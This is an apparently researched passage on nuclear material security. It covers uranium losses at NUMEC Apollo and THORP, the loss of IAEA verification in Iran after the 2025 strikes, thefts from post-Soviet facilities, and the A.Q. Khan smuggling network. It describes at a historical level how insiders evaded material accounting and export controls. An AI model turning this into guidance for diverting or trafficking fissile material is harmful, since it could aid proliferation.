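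An insider may know how large the errors in material accounting are. If he takes less than the loss his plant routinely writes off, no one would question the shortfall, as some of the thefts from former Soviet facilities show.

Metcalf (2011), in *Safeguards Envelope Methodology*, expected future US bulk-handling plants to operate under both the national system and, by voluntary agreement, the international one. Protection against insiders depends on national regulators and operators when international inspectors never see the material, and these regulators and operators publish little about how well their accounts balance.

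### Apollo, 1960s

In the 1960s the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made nuclear fuel from government-owned highly enriched uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 it could not account for about 200 pounds (91 kg) of the uranium, according to *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017). The uranium was for a nuclear-powered rocket intended to fly to Mars.

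According to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, an introduction to the official documents on the case, the Atomic Energy Commission concluded in 1966 that the NUMEC plant had received about 200 kg more uranium-235 than it had returned to customers in products. The commission had to use NUMEC's own records to estimate how much of this the plant had lost in processing, so its estimate of the unexplained amount was only as reliable as the bookkeeping of the company under suspicion. From 1957 to 1978, more than 300 kg of uranium-235 went missing at the plant, or 12 significant quantities by today's measure.

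Some officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, and Mattson, a former NRC official, say in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014) that the evidence persuaded them that it had. In the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, Gilinsky calls the evidence circumstantial and says that he counts as part of it the unexplained losses from the years after 1965, which were even larger.

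Others think the uranium never left Pennsylvania. Thomas reports that many government investigations found no hard evidence of a diversion, and suggests that digging up the plant's old waste dump may be the only way to find out. Prosecutors never charged anyone, and Zalman Shapiro, the company's founder, denied any diversion until his death in 2016.

The material balance cannot show which of these explanations is right, because carelessness and theft can produce the same shortfall, and the waste was already buried by the time the commission looked closely. Gilinsky and Mattson's case rests on intelligence and on the behaviour of the people involved. The material accounts show only that enough uranium was missing to make their theory possible. The commission had also relied heavily on making companies pay for any material they lost, which gives an honest firm a reason to be careful but would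 not deter a thief whose buyer paid well.

### THORP, 2005

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, dissolved spent reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover its uranium and plutonium. In April 2005 staff sent a camera into a sealed concrete cell and found about 83 cubic metres of the solution on the floor. It contained roughly 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

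A pipe had broken where it joined one of the plant's accountancy tanks. The designers had suspended the tank so that staff could weigh its contents, and the tank's movement had gradually fatigued the metal. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the leak had probably begun by August 2004, about eight months before its discovery. During that time, samples from the cell had shown uranium where there should have been none, and instruments had given some sign of rising liquid. Nobody followed these up properly, partly because staff believed that a plant of this design could not leak. A court later fined the operator £500,000.

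Staff did eventually find the loss through accounting. In spring 2005 they noticed that less material had reached the accountancy tanks than the spent fuel should have yielded, so they sent in the camera. But the shortfall took months to show up in the accounts, even though it was very large. The solution was still highly radioactive, so the relevant IAEA timeliness goal would have been three months, and the plant missed even that by a wide margin.

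The leaked solution stayed inside thick walls built to hold spills. No thief could have carried it away, and the operator recovered the plutonium. The leak is still relevant to theft because the plant had several independent ways to notice that 160 kg of plutonium was in the wrong place, yet staff did not act on the warnings their equipment produced. The same was true of the unwatched cameras at Pelindaba and the ignored alarms at Y-12.

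### Iran since June 2025

At Apollo and THORP, people had access to the material but measured it badly or late. In Iran, international inspectors have not been able to measure the material there at all.

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on the first day of the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the other 8 kg from operating records. At 60 per cent, the stock contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Before the attacks, the accounting had been good, with inspectors at Iranian facilities almost every day.

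The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of that month, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The two sides signed an agreement on new procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran terminated it in November. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that by February 2026 inspectors had returned at least once to nearly all the undamaged facilities, but to none of the bombed ones. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the 60 per cent uranium. The IAEA asked to check the tunnels, and Iran refused.

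The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant, whose Russian-supplied fuel is enriched far below the level usable in weapons.

IAEA director general Rafael Grossi wrote in a report dated 13 November 2026 that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors are normally supposed to verify such material every month. On 18 November, Grossi told the IAEA's board that Iran had still provided neither information on its nuclear material nor access for inspectors, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).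 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the next day.

The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted anything. Much of the uranium may still be in the tunnels where inspectors last knew it to be. Iran says monitoring cannot proceed while the US president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also fears that information it gives inspectors will reach its enemies, and points to a US offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme. The IAEA replies that Iran has no right to suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. Iran's fear has some basis, since an accurate inventory with locations would also serve as a target list. But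 withholding that information would also hide a diversion.

Thieves could also target the uranium. If an Iranian guard or a militia took some of it from a damaged site, the IAEA could not detect the theft. Only Iranian officials could, but they may not have a full count and have stopped reporting to anyone outside Iran.

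## Thefts from former Soviet facilities in the 1990s

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's nuclear material in December 1991 without an accurate count of it, unlike Iran, whose officials had an accurate count of their uranium when the attacks began. Frontline's *Loose Nukes* (1996), a US television documentary, put the Soviet stock at 1,400 tons and reported that Soviet nuclear sites had never carried out comprehensive inventories. The first were still under way when the film was made.

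Much of what is known about how weapons-usable material leaves a state's control comes from the thefts that followed. In *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, Potter and Sokova (2002) reviewed the best-supported cases from the newly independent states (NIS) that succeeded the Soviet Union. They found ten involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1992 and mid-1995.

### Soviet security before and after 1991

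The Soviet system controlled people more closely than material. Much of the production of nuclear material took place in cities that appeared on no public map, and outsiders needed KGB permission to enter a nuclear town such as Obninsk. The staff were well paid and closely watched. They had no obvious way to profit from a theft, since an ordinary Soviet citizen could not sell uranium as he might sell gold.

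Fences and guards at Soviet nuclear facilities were meant to stop outsiders. Gennady Pshakin, who coordinated safeguards at the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, told Frontline that staff had talked about attack and war but never about an insider threat. The institute had about 70,000 disks of weapons-usable material, each small enough to fit in a pocket. Until 1994 it had no central system for verifying how much material it had produced or stored, and staff mostly checked the material by weight, which would not reveal a substitute of the same weight.

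No theft of bomb-grade material from the Soviet period is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that the system worked, because without inventories the government could easily have missed a small theft.

In 1991 the controls on people at Soviet nuclear facilities failed, while the material remained there. Inflation wiped out the value of salaries, the security service lost much of its control over staff, and it suddenly seemed possible to find foreign buyers. Camp reports in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that guards at nuclear weapons facilities went unpaid for months at a time. Insiders became the main danger because they already had access and now had a reason to steal.

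Russia had become a weak-link holder, the holder from which material was most likely to escape. This is a serious problem for tiered denial, which relies on powerful states to guard what they hold. The Soviet Union had been one of the world's two most powerful states, and the first known theft began within five months of its dissolution.

### Podolsk, 1992

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked for more than 25 years at Luch, an institute in Podolsk, south of Moscow, that developed nuclear reactors for spacecraft. His job included weighing and recording highly enriched uranium. In Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose heading gets his first name wrong, he described reading a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. His salary no longer covered basic purchases, and he decided to steal uranium too.

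Between May and September 1992 he took a vial or two of uranium at a time while his colleagues were out of the room, and kept it in a jar on his balcony. Investigators later put the total at 1,538 grams, enriched to about 90 per cent.

Luch wrote off up to 3 per cent of its material as irretrievable loss. Smirnov worked carefully and lost less than that, so he could steal some of the difference. Camp, who wrote for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, puts the theft at 1 per cent of the facility's material, which implies that Luch had about 150 kg and could have lost 4.5 kg without prompting an inquiry. The material balance did not reveal the theft because Smirnov kept part of the records himself and stayed within the allowance. Camp argues that a rule against working alone, together with better security at the exits, would probably have exposed him or prevented the theft.

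He had no buyer. He planned to walk around Moscow, visit the offices of Russian and foreign companies, and drop hints. He hoped to make at most $500, about two years' salary, and wanted a refrigerator and a gas stove.

In October Smirnov set off for Moscow with the uranium in a travel bag. At Podolsk station he stopped to greet some neighbours. Police suspected the neighbours of stealing batteries from their factory, and arrested him along with them. According to the US Government Accountability Office's case list, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In either version they were not looking for uranium, and Luch had not noticed any was missing.

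Smirnov expected to go to prison, but the court gave him three years' probation. An investigator told Frontline that Smirnov should not be blamed for his circumstances. The sympathy is understandable, but it meant that the fear of punishment, which the Soviet system had partly relied on, had become much weaker.

### The naval fuel thefts near Murmansk, 1993

Russia's Northern Fleet stored fresh uranium fuel for its submarines around Murmansk, in the far north-west. On 29 July 1993 two sailors stole two fuel rods from the naval base at Andreeva Guba. The rods contained 1.8 kg of uranium enriched to 36 per cent. One of the thieves was the guard on duty at the alarm post, and according to Frontline's *Andreeva Guba*, the theft required only his help.

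The security forces soon discovered that the rods were missing, suspected the guard and recovered the uranium. The two sailors received sentences of four and five years. They claimed that two officers had helped them, but a court acquitted the officers for lack of proof.

A larger theft took place that November at the Sevmorput shipyard, also near Murmansk. A naval officer stole about 4.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 per cent after his brother, who worked at the yard, told him it was poorly guarded. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'* reports that he hid it in a garage. The fuel stayed there for several months while the group looked for a buyer. In June 1994 a suspect's brother asked a colleague whether he knew of a customer, and the colleague told the authorities. Two men received three-and-a-half-year sentences, and a third was acquitted.

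The sailors and the shipyard group found it far easier to steal the fuel than to sell it. The officer's group might have kept its fuel indefinitely if one member had not asked the wrong person for help.

### Munich and Prague, 1994

By 1994 some of the material was reaching Central Europe. On 10 August German police at Munich airport arrested a Colombian and two Spaniards who were smuggling in 363 grams of plutonium on a flight from Moscow. The buyer was an undercover police officer. According to Frontline's *Munich*, he had also posed as the buyer in an earlier operation at Landshut, where police seized less than a gram of highly enriched uranium.

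The Prague case involved more material and no undercover police buyer. On 14 December, a woman speaking poor Czech telephoned the police and told them where nuclear material would change hands that afternoon. The police arrested three men and found 2.7 kg of uranium, enriched to 87.7 per cent, in two metal containers in the men's car.

Jan Rathausky, the lead detective, told Frontline how the uranium had got there. The Russian courier had borrowed money to import expensive German cars and then failed to sell them. An acquaintance offered him a way to pay off the debt. The courier would sell the uranium in Prague, pay the acquaintance $800 per gram and keep the rest. The acquaintance's share would have been more than $2 million. The courier travelled by train with no buyer lined up. He spoke neither Czech nor German, and nobody translated for him during the negotiations. The group hid the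 uranium for about six months while they looked for a buyer.

The sellers said they could supply another 5 kg a month, 40 kg in a single shipment and eventually a tonne. Rathausky could verify only the uranium he had seized, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. But Russian investigators made little effort to check the sellers' claims. When Rathausky questioned the supplier in Moscow, the man admitted having held the uranium for more than half a year but refused to say where he got it. The Russian officers did not press him and let him go home.

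These seizures may all have had the same source. The uranium from Landshut matched the Prague uranium in composition, and US officials believed that both the Prague uranium and the Munich plutonium came from the institute in Obninsk. A Russian security service letter about the Munich case, which Frontline obtained, named an Obninsk man with the same surname as the Prague supplier. If he was the same man, the three German and Czech cases that caused most of the alarm in 1994 came from one supply line. There would then have been fewer thieves than the number of seizures suggested, but one of them would have had repeated access to the material.

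### Later seizures in Georgia and Moldova

Potter and Sokova found no confirmed case from mid-1995 until 1998. Later cases more often seemed to lead south, towards Turkey and the Middle East.

In April 2000 Georgian police arrested four people in Batumi, a Black Sea port near the Turkish border, with 920 grams of uranium enriched to 30 per cent. According to one report, radiation monitors detected the smugglers as they entered Georgia from Russia, and police then followed them. The smugglers were probably heading for Turkey, but investigators did not identify the original thief or a buyer. That September police at Tbilisi airport stopped an attempt to sell a powder containing 0.4 grams of plutonium. The sellers said they had brought their material from Russia and Ukraine.

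Georgia also lost material that nobody has found. A physics institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway region of Abkhazia, had about 2 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent on its inventory in 1992. Fighting then cut the institute off, and when Russian inspectors returned in 1997, they found it abandoned and the uranium gone. A senior official at the institute later said that only 655 grams were missing and that they had turned up in Poland, but then said the total might have been 2 kg or more. Georgia never reported the loss to the IAEA.

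In 2011 police in Chisinau, the capital of Moldova, seized a sample of highly enriched uranium. The case is important because the container was identical to two found earlier, in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), a US investigative newsroom, reports that in all three cases the people holding the uranium claimed to have a larger cache for sale. The claim remains unproven, but experts who have studied the three seizures find it credible.

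The amounts were small. French police found about 5 grams, and accounts of the Bulgarian seizure range from 4 to 10 grams. In the Bulgarian case, a customs officer thought a driver looked like a smuggler, searched his papers and found a document describing uranium. The driver offered a bribe, which led to a full search of the car. He had already tried to sell the uranium in Turkey and was on his way to Romania to look for a buyer. He said he had obtained it in Moldova.

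If the three samples came from one stock, somebody had been trying to sell it for at least twelve years. That suggests a buyer was hard to find, but also that stolen uranium can stay on sale that long without the police finding the main supply.

### Who was buying

Potter and Sokova record how each of the ten early cases came to light.

| Case | Material | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, 1992 | 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | Police arrested the thief over another matter |
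| Vilnius, 1993 | 150 g of highly enriched uranium | Police found it in a shipment of beryllium, another metal |
| Andreeva Guba, 1993 | 1.8 kg of highly enriched uranium | Security forces discovered that fuel rods were missing |
| Sevmorput, 1993 | 4.5 kg of highly enriched uranium | A colleague informed the authorities |
| St Petersburg, 1994 | 3.05 kg of highly enriched uranium | Security agents arrested men trying to sell it |
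| Tengen, Germany, 1994 | 6 g of plutonium | Police were at the suspect's home over another matter |
| Landshut, Germany, 1994 | 0.8 g of highly enriched uranium | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| Munich, 1994 | 363 g of plutonium | Undercover police posed as buyers |
| Prague, 1994 | 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium | An anonymous caller told the police |
| Moscow, 1995 | 1.7 kg of highly enriched uranium | Security agents ran a sting operation |

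Andreeva Guba was the only site where the people responsible for the material noticed that it was gone. Elsewhere the authorities relied on informers, stings and luck.

None of the ten cases has a confirmed terrorist buyer. Potter and Sokova say that most of the purchasers were undercover police or intelligence agents, but they describe only three of the ten cases as stings. Their statement therefore makes sense only for the minority of cases in which anyone offered to buy the material.

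Stings catch sellers and make others wary of unknown buyers, but an eager buyer can also prompt a crime that would not otherwise happen. The Munich smuggler paid $2,000 for a sample in June 1994 and bought another 360 grams in August, which he might not have done without a promising customer. Mark Hibbs, a journalist who covered the nuclear trade, criticised the German operation and said nobody knew whether the Munich case was a small part of a larger problem or all of it.

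The ten seizures together contained about 8 kg of uranium-235 and less than 0.4 kg of plutonium, well under half of one IAEA significant quantity. The only known plot on a larger scale was an alleged attempt by employees of a nuclear facility in Russia's Chelyabinsk region to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. The Russian security service announced in December 1998 that it had foiled the attempt. Some Russian researchers suspect that its regional office made the story up to impress headquarters, and no reports of a trial followed.

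### Nunn-Lugar and the security upgrades

The US Congress began paying to secure Soviet weapons in late 1991, under a law named after its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Much of the early money went to transporting and dismantling weapons. Work to secure nuclear material sped up from 1994, when scientists from US weapons laboratories began arranging security improvements directly with their Russian counterparts.

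The institute in Obninsk was a high priority for the Americans and Russians. They first secured the building that housed its large research reactor and nearly eight tons of bomb-grade material. Then they started to count the disks using gamma-ray detectors, which can tell enriched uranium from a substitute of the same weight. Similar work later spread to dozens of sites. The United States also removed some material, as it did from Kazakhstan in 1994 in Project Sapphire.

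Frontline reported in 1996 that the United States had committed more than $450 million for the following year to nuclear security work in the former Soviet Union. That was small compared with the cost of a nuclear arsenal, but Russia could not have paid for the work on its own for most of the decade.

A programme that relied on fences and detectors was still vulnerable to the economic collapse that had caused the problem, because guards still had to be paid. *Loose Nukes Fears* (Bunn, 1998) collects reports from Russia's financial crisis of that year. In September, a US team visiting the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow saw a building that held 100 kg of highly enriched uranium and had no guard, because the institute could not afford the $200 a month for one. The same month, a sergeant guarding the Mayak complex, which stored over 30 tons of plutonium, shot three colleagues and fled with an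 assault rifle.

International assistance probably doesn't explain the first years of the fall in confirmed thefts after 1995, although some analysts credited it. Obninsk was still counting its disks in 1996, and many other sites had received little help. The upgrades more plausibly made theft harder in the following decade, once more sites had inventories and exit detectors and Russia's economy had recovered.

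Most of the cooperation ended around 2014, as relations broke down over Russia's annexation of Crimea. Russia now has far more money for guards than it had in the 1990s, but US specialists can no longer visit most sites to check that the equipment still works.

### What the IAEA database records

Since the mid-1990s, the IAEA has kept a database of incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material outside regulatory control, with records going back to 1993. It contained 4,626 incidents by the end of 2025, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA connects 359 of these, about 8 per cent, with trafficking or malicious use, and cannot determine the intent behind another 1,120. The other 3,147 are probably unrelated to trafficking or malicious use, such as a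 contaminated load at a scrapyard.

Few of these incidents are related to bombs. Most of the stolen or lost items are radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which thieves may take for their resale or scrap value. IAEA (2019) lists confirmed incidents of trafficking in weapons-usable material from 1993 to 2018, 12 involving highly enriched uranium and two involving plutonium. Most involved gram quantities, but some showed signs that the seized material was a sample from a larger unsecured stock.

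In 2025, only 34 of the 145 participating states reported incidents. They reported 236, up from 147 in 2024, but the IAEA attributes the increase to late reporting of earlier events. Reporting is voluntary, so a state that reported nothing may have had no incidents, or it may have missed or withheld some.

The IAEA's database has missed some of the most important cases. In 2002 Potter and Sokova noted that it left out both Murmansk thefts, the Podolsk theft, and the missing uranium at Sukhumi. Its entries for 1993 to 2001 added up to 8.73 kg of stolen and recovered weapons-usable material, while a Stanford University database listed more than 40 kg. Russian officials have also been inconsistent, at different times denying that any weapons-usable material had been stolen, counting 23 attempted thefts of nuclear material in a decade, and referring to 52 cases of theft.

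### Rare thefts or unseen ones

The known cases from the 1990s could mean that theft was rare and the police caught most of the few people who tried it, or that theft was common and only the thieves who failed became known.

The second account has considerable support. Most of the sites did not notice their losses, and Smirnov would probably have got away with his theft if he had caught a different train. Nothing in the record shows what share of thefts the authorities discovered. If they discovered half, ten known cases imply about ten unknown ones, and if they discovered one in ten, about ninety.

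The known thieves are also likely to be the least capable. Someone who steals uranium without a buyer has to approach strangers, who may be police officers or may call the police. A thief who steals to order for a customer he trusts avoids that risk. The Podolsk and Prague cases involved amateurs, so they are weak evidence of how a professional would have fared.

A professional thief needs a customer, and there is little evidence of capable ones. Sellers spent months or years looking for buyers. No cache of the size they advertised has come to light, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a bomb. Highly enriched uranium stolen in 1993 would still be usable today, so the absence of an attack does not prove that no group has enough for a bomb. But each year without an attack makes it harder to believe that a group willing to use one has had the material since the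 1990s.

Thefts were probably more common than the official lists suggest, and sales to anyone who could have built a weapon were probably very rare. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* (2024) attributes the low probability of nuclear terrorism partly to programmes that secure weapons and material, and partly to the difficulty of making a device. The programmes deserve some credit for later years, but in the early 1990s, when security was at its worst, the shortage of serious buyers probably did more than the guards to keep the material from terrorists.

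## The A.Q. Khan network and the response to it

Unlike the thieves in Podolsk and Murmansk, who had uranium but no buyers, the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had governments as customers. Between 1987 and 2003 his network sold Iran, North Korea and Libya centrifuge technology to enrich their own uranium, and it also gave Libya a nuclear weapon design.

Clary (2005), in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*, called the Khan network the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever. That is fair for technology, but the network is not known to have sold any weapons-usable material, and all its confirmed customers were states. It was a failure of nonproliferation, since a private ring escaped one government's control and helped other governments towards the bomb. It also left weapon designs in private hands, but it did not put a weapon within reach of terrorists.

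### How Khan took the designs

In 1972 Khan joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German group that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco's gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the uranium-235, and Khan's job was to strengthen their metal parts. According to *The A. Q. Khan network*, by the Norwegian defence researchers Breivik and Toft (2007), his limited security clearance did not cover the enrichment plant at Almelo, but his employers let him visit it repeatedly. They also asked him to translate secret documents on Dutch and German centrifuges, and he had 16 days of unsupervised access to the documents.

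Breivik and Toft found no evidence that Pakistan had planted Khan. India tested its first nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. He was told to stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. Like Smirnov at Podolsk, he seems to have decided to steal only once he was in the job.

Frits Veerman, a colleague of Khan's, says he warned his superiors in 1975 after Khan asked him for photographs of the centrifuges. Dutch intelligence was already watching Khan, but US officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that they could follow his activities. FDO moved him off enrichment work that October. At the end of the year he went to Pakistan on holiday and did not come back. He probably took centrifuge designs and a list of about 100 companies that supplied FDO and Urenco.

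The list was valuable because Pakistan lacked the industry to make the parts itself. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but the case collapsed two years later because the authorities had not properly served him the summons.

### From buying to selling

Pakistan began ordering components from Urenco's suppliers in August 1975, while Khan was still in the Netherlands. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished centrifuge tubes even though the Dutch government had asked them not to. The government had no export ban to invoke, and the order was too large for the companies to refuse. Khan ran the new enrichment plant at Kahuta and its laboratory, which Pakistan renamed Khan Research Laboratories in 1981. The plant was producing weapons-grade uranium on a large scale by the mid-1980s.

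A network that buys this equipment needs few changes to start selling it, because its members already know which firms make which parts and which ports have lax checks. In the mid-1980s Khan began to order about twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence agencies reportedly noticed but could not work out why. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuge, the P-1, with the more advanced P-2, which gave Khan a stock of used P-1s to sell.

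### What each customer received

| Customer | Period | Main deliveries | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 1987 to the late 1990s | P-1 drawings and sample machines, used P-1s, parts for 500 more, P-2 drawings | $3 million for two containers of used machines |
| North Korea | late 1990s to about 2000 | about two dozen centrifuges, drawings, measuring equipment | unknown, possibly missiles |
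| Libya | about 1990 to 2003 | 20 complete P-1s, parts for 200 more, two P-2s, many P-2 parts, uranium gas, a weapon design | $100 million to $200 million |

Iran says it took only some of what the network offered in 1987 and turned down items related to making weapon components. The used machines still carried traces of highly enriched uranium from Pakistan, and some were defective, so the drawings were more useful. Albright and Hinderstein (2006), in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, judged that even limited help let Iran skip many difficult stages of research.

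Least is known about Khan's dealings with North Korea. He reportedly made up to 13 trips there in the 1990s, when Pakistan was short of money and was buying North Korean missiles. Some analysts think Pakistan paid for them with centrifuge technology. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, insisted it had paid cash, although he later acknowledged in his memoirs that nuclear secrets had gone to North Korea.

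Libya's account is the most complete because its government gave up the programme and opened its files. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Khan first made Libya an offer in January 1984, but a senior official declined because the project seemed too demanding for the country. Libya bought some centrifuge information around 1990 and felt it had overpaid. It resumed contact in 1995, and from 2000 it ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges and the equipment to run them. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the finished plant could have made about 250 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for roughly ten bombs.

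Libya was a long way from that when it stopped. It did not get a single P-1 running properly until October 2000, and it never completed a group of linked machines. The P-2 parts that arrived from December 2002 included none of the rotating ones. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a Royal United Services Institute commentary, points out that much of the equipment barely left its packing crates. The price is also uncertain. When the CIA told the Libyans it thought Khan had charged them $100 million, they replied that they had thought it was $200 million.

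Khan's network also approached governments that did not buy. In October 1990 an intermediary offered Iraq help with enrichment and a weapon design, but Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample, which they say never came. Egypt and Syria reportedly turned down offers. Khan visited Afghanistan sometime between 1997 and 2003, and other Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden, but there is no public evidence that the network sold anything to a terrorist group.

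A terrorist group would have had little use for most of what the Khan network offered, since even Libya, with oil money, a state laboratory and two decades of effort, could not get centrifuges working in large numbers. That difficulty protected against nuclear terrorism more effectively than any precaution Pakistan took. But it did not limit the usefulness of the weapon designs, which would be some help to any group that already had fissile material.

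### The workshops and brokers

The Libyan order required about a million parts, since each of the 10,000 machines had roughly 100 components. The network had most of them made outside Pakistan, in workshops that each specialised in a few parts.

Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ran the network's hub in Dubai, where a computer company served as a front for shipments and payments. In December 2001 he signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian workshop, SCOPE, for 25,000 aluminium components. Urs Tinner worked there as a consultant. His father Friedrich, a Swiss engineer, allegedly supplied centrifuge parts from around Europe, and Urs's brother Marco sent equipment to the workshop. A South African firm built the system for feeding uranium gas through the centrifuges. Machine tools came from or through Spain and Italy, and Turkish companies allegedly supplied electrical parts.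 Most of this passed through Dubai, where the network repackaged it under false papers.

The Malaysian contract covered only about one part in forty, so a factory worker could not easily have guessed what the finished product was for. Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's staff believed they were supplying the gas industry, though US officials reportedly doubted this. The arrangement also got around export controls, which covered complete centrifuges and their major parts but often not the simpler components.

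The IAEA traced Libya's equipment to entities in 13 countries. In 2006, Mohamed ElBaradei, then its director general, said the whole network involved 30 companies in 30 countries. Some suppliers may not have known what they were part of, so even a precise count would not show how many people knowingly took part.

### Whether Pakistan's government approved

Clary quotes Khan telling Pakistani television viewers on 4 February 2004 that the sales were "invariably initiated at my behest". Musharraf's government has said the same. In his study of Pakistan's nuclear command, Clary concluded that Khan was largely a rogue actor outside state oversight. According to the newspaper Dawn's summary of his reasoning, there was no proof that the Pakistani state knew of the transfers, the transfers carried great dangers and small benefits for the state, and the people who visibly profited were Khan and his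 associates. Clary argues that Khan escaped oversight because Pakistan had wanted a bomb quickly and had given him the freedom to get one.

Breivik and Toft are much more sceptical. Khan could use cargo planes, and nobody inspected his goods at customs. At an arms fair in Karachi in November 2000, his laboratory's staff offered brochures for nuclear technology and assured visitors that the government had approved everything for export. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, has acknowledged that Khan told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran, but says Khan assured him they were outdated. Two US officials say Beg spoke to them about sharing nuclear technology with Iran. One described a deal for oil and conventional weapons, and the other reported a threat, which Beg denies making.

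Khan's own accounts of the network are unreliable. He claimed that he acted alone, that army officers approved the sales, and that associates of Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto pressed him to sell to Iran. According to Dawn's *Reports on nuclear blueprints rejected*, he told the newspaper in 2008 that he had confessed under pressure and had never smuggled nuclear secrets. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly before he died in 2021.

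Pakistan's government probably knew more about some sales than others. Albright and Hinderstein think it most likely knew about those to North Korea, and its missile purchases from that country gave it a motive. Beg's own account means that at least the head of the army knew of one transfer to Iran. The Libyan deal fits Clary's description best. Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001 to stop him, he says, from passing on more secrets. But the Malaysian contract dates from that December, and Libya received the weapon design at about the same time, so the network no longer needed the laboratory or, apparently, the state's permission.

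According to the Arms Control Association, a US non-profit organisation, Pakistan began to investigate Khan in 2000, and its intelligence service raided a plane he had chartered to fly to North Korea but found nothing. Whether senior officials were deceived or complicit, Pakistan did a poor job of guarding the technology that other governments had failed to keep from it. Anyone who tolerates a state's possession of something dangerous has to consider that its officials could be deceived or complicit.

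### The exposure of the network

Western intelligence agencies had followed Khan since the 1970s. The Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again* calls it remarkable that they made so little attempt to break up his network in more than two decades. One reason was that the United States needed Pakistan as an ally against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, so it waived its sanctions on the country from 1981 to 1989. Another was that agencies learn more from a smuggler who is still at work. Iran received centrifuge drawings while the agencies watched Khan, though watching a smuggler for a few months can be sensible.

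By 2003 the United States and Britain had informants inside the network and decided to act. On 4 October that year the German-owned cargo ship BBC China, on its way from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. US and Italian officials removed five containers with thousands of centrifuge components, the fourth shipment from the Malaysian factory. They missed some parts from Turkey on the same ship, which Libya itself later reported.

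The seizure gave the two governments evidence they could show without revealing their informants. Libya was already negotiating with them, and on 19 December it announced it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. Iran had disclosed in October that it had foreign suppliers, after IAEA inspectors pressed it to explain the enriched uranium on its machines. In early 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, warned Musharraf by telephone that the United States would soon go public. Khan's arrest and televised confession followed.

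### The files on the Tinners' computers

The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Investigators could remove and count centrifuges, and they could seal the paper weapon design from Libya and move it to Washington, but electronic files, like model weights, can be copied without anything going missing.

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers from the Tinner family that held more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, reports that these included designs for smaller and more sophisticated weapons than the 1960s Chinese design found in Libya. The Tinners had been working for the CIA, probably since 2003, but apparently had not told it about these designs. Pakistan said publicly that no foreigner had access to its nuclear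 designs. Albright writes that its officials were shocked when the IAEA privately told them about the designs, because they realised these had to be Pakistan's own.

The Swiss cabinet decided on 14 November 2007 to destroy everything the police had seized from the Tinner family, including all copies. It said it wanted to keep the weapon plans out of the wrong hands. A foreign diplomat told Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, that the Swiss instead wanted to erase evidence of the family's work for Western intelligence. The destruction took place in early 2008 under IAEA supervision.

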